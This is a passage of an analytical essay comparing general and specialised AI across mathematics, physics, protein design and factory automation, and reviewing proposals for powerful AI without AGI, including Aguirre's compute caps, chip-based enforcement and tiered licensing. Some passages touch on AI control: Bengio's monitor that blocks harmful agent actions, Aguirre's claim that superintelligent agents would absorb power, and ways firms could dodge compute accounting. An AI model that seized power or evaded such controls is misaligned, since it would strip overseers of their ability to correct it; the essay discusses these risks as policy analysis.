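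The 2024 systems and the 2025 model that overtook them all combined specialised and general elements. AlphaProof was a specialised system, but it contained a pre-trained language model, and its developers had used Gemini to translate about a million practice problems into Lean. The 2025 model was a version of Gemini, a general model, but Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it received extra training in proving theorems, a selection of good solutions to other problems, and some general hints about Olympiad questions.

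This was still a real change, because the 2024 systems needed people to put each problem into a form they could handle, and removing that step is a large part of automation. General models also continued to advance after the Olympiad. By autumn 2026, AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

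### Fifty calculations in physics

Olympiad problems are all of one type, but the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) come from across theoretical physics, from fluid flow to black holes. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for unpublished research calculations, and they doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

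One of the problems concerns a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A solver would have to find an earlier paper on a five-dimensional version, change its equations, write a program to solve them numerically, and handle the points where the equations break down. This took one of the earlier paper's authors about a day.

The agents had a computer and access to the web, but no hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of about $2.33. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five models tested got 21. The specialists found that several other apparent errors by Astra were mistakes in their own solutions. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and solving it required a rather loose reading of the question. Without web access Astra still got 46, so it must have memorised a good deal of the physics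 literature.

No set of specialised systems has done anything comparable to Astra's work, partly because Astra could write a new program for each problem. A script that solves one set of equations is about as narrow as software can be, but here a general system wrote it on request and used it only once.

These calculations had definite answers, though, and Chandra and colleagues stress that such calculations come late in research, after somebody has found a question worth asking and turned it into something calculable. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting and are poor at switching to an easier related problem when the first proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues could not measure this and say that other physicists may have had different experiences.

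Models scored lower on a second test. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the conditions of published results and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without tools, the models solved between 19 and 74 per cent of the problems completely. Most did better with tools, but the models still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument. The scores may be lower partly because Zhang and colleagues graded the intermediate steps, whereas Chandra and colleagues checked only final answers.

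### Uneven results inside an AI company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents, working alone, finish the tasks that its researchers give them. In October 2026 they completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved, so these numbers don't measure the models alone.

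The results vary a great deal with the kind of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

In the last row, which is the closest to ordinary engineering, three attempts in four failed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern across broader categories, with 69 per cent for communication, 58 for analysis and 43 for building research infrastructure. The agents also struggled to plan experiments, and work that looked finished sometimes needed substantial correction.

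A model can do 98 per cent of a set of physics calculations that take an expert up to a day, yet agents from the same company fail more than half the time at jobs of two to four hours. The length of the work can't explain this difference. The physics problems were complete as written and each had one right answer, but a job inside a company depends on a large body of existing code, colleagues' intentions and unwritten standards. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues on similar grounds that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work, because their designers favour tasks that a computer can mark. He is right about the gap, but a success rate that doubles in seven months hardly suggests that general systems are unsuited to the work.

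People also still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that the researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they named. Some described working out ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. In a small survey, however, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

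None of this favours specialised systems. They could take over monitoring training runs, which is repetitive and has clear signs of trouble, but the other jobs differ too much from one another for anyone to build a specialised system for each.

### Where the specialists still lead

Protein science is a good test of the limits of general models because its specialised systems are so strong. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design protein shapes by reasoning and writing code. In computer tests, the latest model performed about as well as specialised models or better on most tasks. The GPT‑6 models were clearly weaker at predicting a protein's complete structure, the task AlphaFold performs.

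The laboratory results came from combining GPT-6.2 with a specialised tool. GPT-6.2 designed shapes meant to attach to five target proteins, some connected with cancer, and the tool then worked out which sequences would fold into those shapes. About 11 per cent of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in Nature. OpenAI's head of life sciences research said that specialised systems were still necessary for key steps.

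The same report describes a test by the researcher Xinming Tu in which Anthropic's Claude models predicted the sequences of obscure bacterial proteins better than specialised protein models did. Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data instead of having learned how proteins work. That possibility matters more for designing something really new than for everyday work on familiar types of protein.

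Specialised systems have kept improving. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, trained a protein model on about 2.8 billion sequences and used its system to design proteins that attached to five cancer and immune targets, with a computer search that took days. Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind spin-off, says its new system is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drug-like molecules fit proteins unlike those it trained on (The Decoder, *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*).

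A general model has an advantage even when it performs only as well as a specialised one. Specialised protein models accept certain kinds of input, and adding a new kind can require changing the software or retraining the model. With a general model, OpenAI's researchers could specify a single chemical bond, or how many coils a protein should have, in the prompt. If a drug project needs ten specialised models, someone has to know all ten and pass results between them. A human scientist has usually done this, but a general model can now do part of the job.

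### Can a narrow skill exist without the broad ones?

General models may lead in so many fields only because companies have spent the most on them. If so, equally good narrow systems might be possible, and perhaps cheaper and safer. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied making such systems by training a network only on the narrow skill and by extracting the skill from a broader network.

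In an invented puzzle, a neural network receives a string of ones and zeros in which the first four digits act as switches. If the first switch is on, the network must determine whether four particular positions later in the string contain an odd or even number of ones. It has to learn from examples which positions these are. Each of the other three switches works the same way with its own four positions. When all four switches are on, the network must determine whether the 16 positions together contain an odd or even number of ones.

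The combined task is very hard to learn directly because a partial solution does no better than guessing. This is true even of a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions, since the last one can still switch the answer between odd and even.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one, and 27 learned the combined task. They trained another 40 on the combined task alone, for up to two billion examples, and none learned it. The first group probably learned the four simple answers in one layer and combined them in the next, so no part of the network had to deal with 16 positions at once. Networks with only one such layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded.

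If engineering skills build on each other like this, a system trained only on finished bridge designs might never learn to design bridges, although one that had also learned arithmetic, geometry and the behaviour of steel could. We can't use the No Free Lunch theorem to tell whether they do, because it averages over all possible problems. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars learn to drive without reading the internet. AlphaFold also learned to predict protein structures without broad training. The experiment therefore shows that broad training is sometimes necessary for a narrow skill, but not how often, or how broad the training has to be. It used four simple versions of the same puzzle, whereas a model that writes software has also learned subjects as different as Roman history and cookery.

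For the second method, they trained networks on two separate families of these puzzles, then tried to remove one skill and keep the other by deleting the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted. Results varied between networks, but in many the unwanted skill partly survived and came back after a little more training, because both skills used the same neurons. When they first trained the network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushes unneeded connections towards zero, they could delete more neurons and the unwanted skill did not return.

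They then tried more realistic cases. For recognising handwritten even digits, cutting down a large network produced accurate networks that were smaller than those made by training a small network from scratch or training it to imitate the large one. For Python code, they deleted parts of a small version of Meta's Llama model and retrained the rest. This again took less data than the alternatives, if the general model already existed. Surprisingly, deleting parts at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, so the model apparently had no separate set of "Python neurons" to keep.

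Michaud and colleagues did not check whether the reduced language models had lost their other abilities, so the models may have been smaller without being much narrower. Better ways of cutting down the models might also give better results. Still, the most efficient way to get a good narrow model in these tests was to start from a general one, which fits the rest of the evidence. A company could therefore use only narrow systems in its factory, even though those systems were made from a general one elsewhere.

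### A thousand simple devices

The case for specialised machines is much stronger in physical production than in writing software or predicting a shape, which involve no physical handling. Drexler makes this case in *Toward deep automation*, an article in his AI Prospects series. Mass production already depends on machines that each make one movement very fast, so he thinks the popular picture of an automated factory, with humanoid robots building more humanoid robots, is neither credible nor realistic.

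He imagines a product that takes 1,000 movements to make. A general-purpose robot could make them one after another, and 1,000 such robots could work side by side. Or the product could pass along a chain of 1,000 simple devices, each making a single movement. Suppose each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast.

1. At the same speed, the chain would produce as much as 1,000 robots, because a finished product leaves the end each time the devices move.
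2. At ten times the speed, it produces as much as 10,000 robots.
3. The 1,000 devices together cost as much as ten robots.
4. For the same money, the chain therefore produces 1,000 times as much.

The figures are illustrative, but the conclusion holds up well with different ones. If the devices cost a tenth as much as a robot and were only twice as fast, the chain would still produce 20 times as much for the money.

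The chain is worth building only if someone wants a very large number of identical products. If a robot takes one second for each movement, it makes about 31,500 products a year, and the chain makes 315 million. A buyer who needs 31,500 is better off with one robot, since the chain costs ten times as much and would stand idle nearly all the time. Even without counting the cost of designing it, the chain is cheaper only above about 315,000 products a year.

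Design costs raise that threshold further, and this is where Drexler expects AI to matter most. Designing 1,000 special devices takes a great deal of engineering. If AI can do that work, and computer-controlled machine tools can make the parts, a chain becomes worthwhile for much smaller quantities. He concludes that AI-enabled design, rather than AI-controlled robots, is the key to this kind of automation. A BBC report he cites gives a modest example, a Chinese company's chess-playing robot that can do almost nothing except move chess pieces. The company found that the robot's arm would push the price to about $40,000, used AI to do some of the engineers' work, and says it got the cost down to $1,000.

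Drexler treats the assembly of these special machines as hard to automate but unimportant, because a factory does it only occasionally. That seems right for assembly but too optimistic about repair. Suppose each device fails once in a billion movements, which at ten movements a second means once in about three years. In a line of 1,000 devices, one would then fail about every 28 hours. Swapping a standard part is a narrow job, and spare devices could keep the line moving. But a fault can also start in one device and show up in another, or come from a bad batch of material, and somebody has to find the cause.

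### What factories still need people for

Experience suggests that such problems are serious. In the 1980s General Motors tried to build a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, that would make axles with hardly any people, but the attempt failed. Chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world, with machines that carry silicon wafers from one step to the next. They still employ many technicians and engineers to maintain the equipment and find out why chips are faulty.

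Some factories run almost unattended. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* gives the examples of FANUC, which uses robots to assemble robots, and Xiaomi, which makes phones. Their robots repeat the same movements with little variation, and people have to reprogram them whenever the process changes. Most industrial robots cost less than their installation and set-up, because each part has to arrive in exactly the same place and position.

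The work still done by hand mostly involves materials or parts that vary. Cloth is limp and folds unpredictably, so people still do nearly all sewing. Some manufacturers stiffen the fabric with chemicals so that a robot can handle it like sheet metal. People also install most of the wiring in cars, grind rough metal off castings that all come out slightly different, and take apart electric-car batteries of many designs. Stiffening the cloth is a small example of Drexler's approach, since it changes the material to suit a simple machine. That approach won't help with old batteries, because recyclers had no say in how they were made.

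For jobs like these, developers are training general robot models, which take a camera image and an instruction and produce movements. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example, succeeded in 62 per cent of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor. Later models have improved on this, but factories need far greater reliability. A robot that got 99.9 per cent of its movements right would complete a 1,000-movement product without an error only 37 per cent of the time. It might notice some errors and try again, but this would slow it down, and a simple device is already faster.

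General robots therefore look most useful where quantities are small and conditions vary, or where a factory's owner doesn't want to rebuild it. Policy Gradients compares humanoid robots to the first electric motors in factories. Owners put the motors where the steam engine had been, and gained little until engineers rearranged the whole floor to suit the motors.

### A narrow machine with a general designer

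A finished production machine rarely has to be general. When it seems to need broad abilities, engineers can often redesign the product or the machine's surroundings so that narrower ones are enough. The exceptions are repair, recycling and other work on things that arrive in an unknown state. Unforeseen breakdowns in the lunar factories pose a similar problem.

Whether the designer has to be general is harder to settle. Until recently, people designed every specialised system, including AlphaFold. Where software has taken over some of this work, as in Design Conductor or the scripts that Astra wrote for its physics problems, the software was general. These cases show that a general system can do the work and is at present the easiest way to automate it, but they don't prove that the work requires one. Drexler's services model allows for a large collection of specialised designers, such as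 one for gearboxes and another for conveyor belts, and nobody has shown this to be impossible.

The puzzle experiment suggests that specialised designers might be unable to learn their trades without wider training. They might also struggle to fit their work into a production line, since the agents at OpenAI did worst at fitting new code into a large existing system. The designer of one device has to know what the neighbouring devices do, what the material is like and what the customer will accept, which requires knowledge from more than one trade.

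The more often a factory's work changes, the more often it needs its designer. A plant that made the same bolt for 30 years could use a general system once, to design the line, and then run on simple controllers with occasional visits from a repairer. A plant that brings out a new phone every year needs the designer every year. An economy that kept developing new products would need general ability all the time, even if every factory machine were as simple as Drexler's single-motion devices.

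## Who now proposes powerful AI tools without AGI, and could the limit hold?

In 1986 Drexler could leave human-like AI out of his forecast because nobody knew how to build it. Most people who now want powerful AI without AGI think companies know how to build AGI, or soon will, and want governments or the companies themselves to decide not to build it. They therefore have to define exactly which systems nobody should build.

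### What each proposal rules out

The most detailed answer comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) matches the letters of AGI to three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems that are strong in all three. A self-driving car has autonomy without generality, AlphaFold has intelligence without either, and GPT-4 had generality but was neither very autonomous nor expert. He would "close the gates" to systems that combine all three, and to superintelligence, which would far surpass the combined expertise of humanity.

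Aguirre's definition of AGI is more demanding than most. His "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as the top experts, which no single person can do. He calls a system that performs a broad range of tasks at an average human level "human-competitive", and thinks people can live with it if they manage it well. Many researchers would call that system an AGI, so his plan for a world without AGI may still include AGI as they define it.

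The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, published a scenario for 2035 in which people rely on tool AI. The institute's *AI Pathways* describes controllable systems, often narrow in scope, that speed up progress without replacing human judgement and without "too much general or agentic intelligence". No one could enforce "too much" as a limit. Someone involved in the project commented below the institute's announcement that the experts they interviewed liked tool AI mostly as an interim solution that would keep open the option of building AGI later.

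Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, would leave agency out of AI without limiting how much it may understand. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would form theories that could explain the data, and the other would answer questions by weighing those theories and estimate how uncertain each answer is. The system would have no goals in the world and take no actions in it. It could help researchers, or estimate the chance that another AI's next action would do harm, so that a program could block the action if the chance was too high.

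Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, keeps the term "superintelligence" but narrows its meaning. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) he describes systems that work on particular problems, tend to specialise in one field and stay within limits that people set. Medical diagnosis is one of his main examples. He rejects an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. But these are the stated intentions of a company competing with other AI companies, and nobody outside the company can enforce them.

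The shortest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. Its signatories, who include Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so the prohibition would not cover an AGI that merely matched people.

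Three imaginary machines show how far the proposals differ. The verdicts below apply each definition and are not the authors' own.

| Proposal | Knows more than any expert about everything, but only answers questions | Does any office job unaided, about as well as a typical worker | Treats patients unaided, better than any doctor, and does nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Allowed with audits, within his computing limits | Allowed with audits | Allowed with audits |
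| Foresight Institute | Probably too general | Too general and too agentic | Only if doctors keep the final decision |
| Scientist AI | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Humanist superintelligence | Unclear | Probably too broad | Fits if people set firm limits |
| October 2025 statement | Prohibited for now | Allowed | Allowed |

### Rejecting the word and keeping the thing

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also avoids the term AGI, but for a different reason, and citing him as an expert who expects to manage without AGI misreads him. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he calls the term imprecise and burdened with science fiction, and writes "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use everything a person working at a computer can, and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. He imagines millions of copies,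 which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be strong in all three of Aguirre's properties. Aguirre answers that we don't need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses" because human experts with good tools can do the work. An essay in Prospect treats powerful AI and AGI as the same thing, and contrasts both with AI designed as a tool.

Other changes of name are even less informative about the machines. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence" (Sinha 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). In that sense, a ban on superintelligence would cover products already on sale. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion, a threshold that a chatbot could reach through more subscription sales.

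*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) rejects AGI as a research goal. It cites critics who question the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI, and notes that researchers dispute what intelligence and generality mean. This dispute is a problem for people who want to forbid AGI as well as for those who want to build it, since a law can't prohibit something that nobody can identify. Aguirre partly avoids the problem by basing his rules on amounts of computing and his three properties.

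### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think of AI as a tool, but they don't think a ban on AGI is needed to keep it one. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades, and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

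They separate the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the spread of those products, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars learned by a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Factory owners needed almost 40 years to reorganise their buildings, jobs and training around electric motors. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

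Narayanan and Kapoor describe general ability as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task. AGI would be the top rung, where the effort is zero. The effort has almost vanished for translation, but not for costly, risky work. Their essay "AGI is not a milestone" argues that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects. If so, there is no obvious place to put Aguirre's gates. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

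In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without people. Aguirre has a similar triple, but he wants to forbid combining all three, while Narayanan reports that his combination doesn't yet work. The obstacle is reliability. An agent with a 70 per cent success rate may always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a company can give it just those. But if it may fail unpredictably at any task, the company can't leave it alone with anything important. Narayanan's team found that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

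The keynote is less convincing about creativity. In July 2026 Narayanan thought language models were nowhere near matching the great moments of human scientific insight, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. By that autumn AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is hard to count as a minor exception. But computers can check answers in mathematics, and the distinction between problems that can be checked this way and those that can't matters most in the group's latest work.

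Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between what AI can do when success is easy to verify and what it can do on open-ended tasks. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. But the three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. This changes the emphasis, if not the conclusion, of the 2025 essay, which had rejected a sudden takeoff and declined to look beyond it.

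Kapoor and colleagues also point out that the industry's boosters and many of its harshest critics both assume that how capable the models are will determine what happens to society. These critics concentrate on slowing AI development. Kapoor and colleagues agree that a slower pace can gain valuable time, but they expect very capable models to remain widely available. They would put more effort into making society more resilient to accidents and misuse.

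Aguirre has changed his plan less. In August 2026 the website of *Keep The Future Human* still listed computing limits and stricter liability among its main measures. His later essay, "Control Inversion", argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their makers, a point he had already made in 2025.

### What a limit on computing would catch

Aguirre would limit each model to 10²⁷ calculations in total, most of which go into training, and each running system to 10²⁰ calculations per second. In early 2025 the leading models had used about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ calculations for training, so he left some room for growth. A computing cluster running at the speed limit would contain about 50,000 of the B200 chips described earlier, and it would reach the limit on total calculations after 116 days.

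The speed limit is harder to interpret, because how many people a system at the limit could match depends on the model and the task. Aguirre estimates that a model needs roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second to process text as fast as a person, so a system at the limit could process as much text as at least 10,000 people. But OpenAI's o3 probably used 10²¹ to 10²² calculations on each of a set of puzzles that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. To keep up with one person on those puzzles, it would have needed the full 10²⁰ calculations per second that the limit allows.

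Computing has one great advantage as a target, which is that it needs scarce hardware. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre would have the chips themselves help to enforce the rules:

- A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message. If the answer arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres, because the signal can't travel faster than light.
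- A chip could refuse to connect to any chip that is not on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters.
- A chip could run for only a certain number of calculations before it needs new permission, so a regulator could stop a model by withholding it.

He would also count computing in a way that makes evasion harder. Companies often train a small model on the answers of a large one, a process called distillation. Under his rules, the small model's total would include all the computing that went into the large one. It would also include the computing used to generate any AI-made training data, traced back to the point where a person significantly changed the material. A company could exploit that cutoff by paying people to edit the data. The total also excludes training runs that people judge to be failures, so a company could run a hundred experiments and report only the one it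 kept.

Better methods are a bigger problem for the limit. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to recognise images at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, the same capability would need only about a hundredth of the computing after five years, and regulators would have to cut the limit from 10²⁷ calculations to about 10²⁵ to keep capability where it was. By then ordinary companies would own enough hardware to reach the lower limit. Aguirre admits that the limit might not stay useful for very long, and presents it as a way to gain time.

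A computing limit also misses small but dangerous systems. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰ calculations, five million times less than his cap. An equally small system expert in viruses could do great harm. Aguirre would regulate such a system more strictly because of its subject. That moves him away from his three properties and closer to Wang and colleagues, who want regulators to start from how people use a system.

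### Limits on autonomy and breadth

For systems below the cap, Aguirre relies on liability first and licensing later. The developer of a system that is strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, even without fault, and executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. The licensing scheme has five tiers:

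| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | A documented case that it is safe, and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
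| 4 | Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A limit on autonomy would cover a program that trades shares or runs a laboratory by itself. It would be harder to apply to the models inside such programs, because developers can easily turn a tool into an agent. Aguirre anticipated this and counts a system as autonomous if people can "easily" make it so. But by late 2026 that was true of nearly every capable general-purpose model, so hardly any could qualify as passive. Aguirre grants that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Bengio's design is an attempt at such a system, trained to explain and predict and never rewarded for getting things done.

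A limit on breadth would cover general-purpose models, even those that only answer questions, but not AlphaFold. It works less well for combinations of systems. Aguirre approves of combining many limited systems into one that is "highly general and highly capable", provided people can monitor and control how the parts work together, and he cites Drexler's AI services as an example. A regulator who tested each part separately would approve a combination that could do everything an AGI does, while one who tested the whole would put the arrangement Aguirre recommends in his own second or third tier. The outcome depends on the controls between the parts, which neither test examines.

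### A drug-design system under Aguirre's criteria

Suppose a company builds a drug-design system on a general-purpose model from late 2026. The model reads the literature, proposes molecules, and uses a specialised program to predict how they will attach to a protein. It then recommends which ones to make, and a chemist approves every order.

The system is strong in intelligence, which for a general model means matching experts across a broad range of tasks. It is also strong in generality, because it learned chemistry along with many other subjects. The company wouldn't make it narrow by blocking every question that isn't about drugs, since a narrow system must be designed and trained for a limited set of tasks.

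By Aguirre's test, the system is also strong in autonomy, even though the chemist has final approval. The company could remove the approval step in an afternoon, and the model would keep choosing and ordering molecules. That puts the system in tier 3, along with an agent that could run a whole business, and whoever trained the underlying model should have obtained official approval beforehand. If training took more than 10²⁷ calculations, nobody may use the model at all.

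The company could get into a lower tier by changing the design. A modest general model could talk to the chemist and pass the hard predictions to specialised programs, so that no single part was both broad and expert. Aguirre expects developers to do something like this, perhaps by spending half of a computing budget on general training and half on one field. The company would lose a stronger general model's ability to write a new program when no existing tool fits the problem, as GPT-6 Astra did with the physics calculations. A chemist would have to notice the problem and find someone to write the program.

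The company could also use distillation, training a small model on the large one's answers about drugs and then discarding the large one. The large model's computing would still count toward the limit, and a regulator would have to test whether the small model was really narrow. Michaud and colleagues did not check this when they cut down their language models.

The criteria are least useful for the danger most specific to this product. A program that predicts which molecules will treat disease can often help someone find lethal ones, even if it is narrow and has no autonomy. A purely specialised version would be in tier 1 unless regulators made an exception, as Aguirre suggests for virology.

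### How much would people lose?

Aguirre claims that tools can provide almost everything people want from AGI. His largest concession is on medicine, where he writes that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and that "this is a real cost". He replies that almost everyone still benefits eventually if people wait until they can build AGI safely, whereas nobody may benefit if they rush and lose control. This is a strong argument for a delay of a few years, but it weakens as the delay grows, because more people die before the cures arrive.

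How much a limit would delay cures depends on what slows medical progress now. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes twelve. An AGI that found the drug instantly would shorten the process from sixteen years to twelve, and a tool that halved the search time would shorten it to fourteen. The limit would then delay each drug by two years. Kapoor and colleagues add that trials need not stay so slow, and ask what prevents more testing by computer simulation. If better AI could replace part of the trials, a limit on AI would cause a longer delay.

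Most manufactured products don't go through anything like a clinical trial, so the loss in manufacturing could be larger. Gubrud argued that the supply of people limits the scale of industry, and Aguirre's plan would deliberately keep people in the places where Gubrud thought they limited it. Production could still grow a great deal. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that GPT-4 and its contemporaries could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) makes a similar claim about today's much stronger models. Neither estimate covers the self-expanding industries of the earlier proposals, which would soon outgrow the supply of human supervisors.

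### Competition between companies and states

A company that stops alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI accounted for this pressure in its 2025 safety rules, stating that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more tests, after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. The testers then said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

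States have the same problem on a larger scale. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins super intelligence "wins". Aguirre argues that a race between the United States and China would decide only "which nation superintelligence gets first", because neither government could control the result. He wants each government to conclude independently that it shouldn't build superintelligence, and then to sign an agreement with inspections like those for nuclear material. The United States would first pause very large training runs, and could lift the pause if other countries didn't follow.

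This reply works only on leaders who believe they would lose control. A president who thinks his engineers can control AGI has a strong reason to race, and so does one who suspects that his rival thinks this. Aguirre cites genetically engineered soldiers as a precedent, since armies could probably develop them but have chosen not to. But no government expects such soldiers to decide a war by themselves, and he acknowledges that attempts to stop major powers from getting a technology they strongly want have a poor record. His hardware controls would help as long as all advanced chips came from a few friendly companies, but a country that could make its own chips could leave out the permission system.

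### Closing a gate that systems have partly passed

When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, he thought that o3, with the right tools, might be competitive with experts in mathematics, programming and some sciences. The models of late 2026 are well beyond that, so some arguably belong in his third tier already. He wanted the limit in place before people start using such a system because, he warns, it is exceedingly difficult to withdraw afterwards.

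80,000 Hours suggests that companies stop building more powerful models while everyone keeps using the existing ones. This would be much easier to accept than a recall. But the existing models are already general, expert at a great deal and easy to turn into agents, which is the combination Aguirre wanted to prevent. If Narayanan is right, people avoid giving them important work unsupervised mainly because they still fail unpredictably. The limit would therefore depend heavily on models staying unreliable, and reliability is the improvement that customers ask for most.
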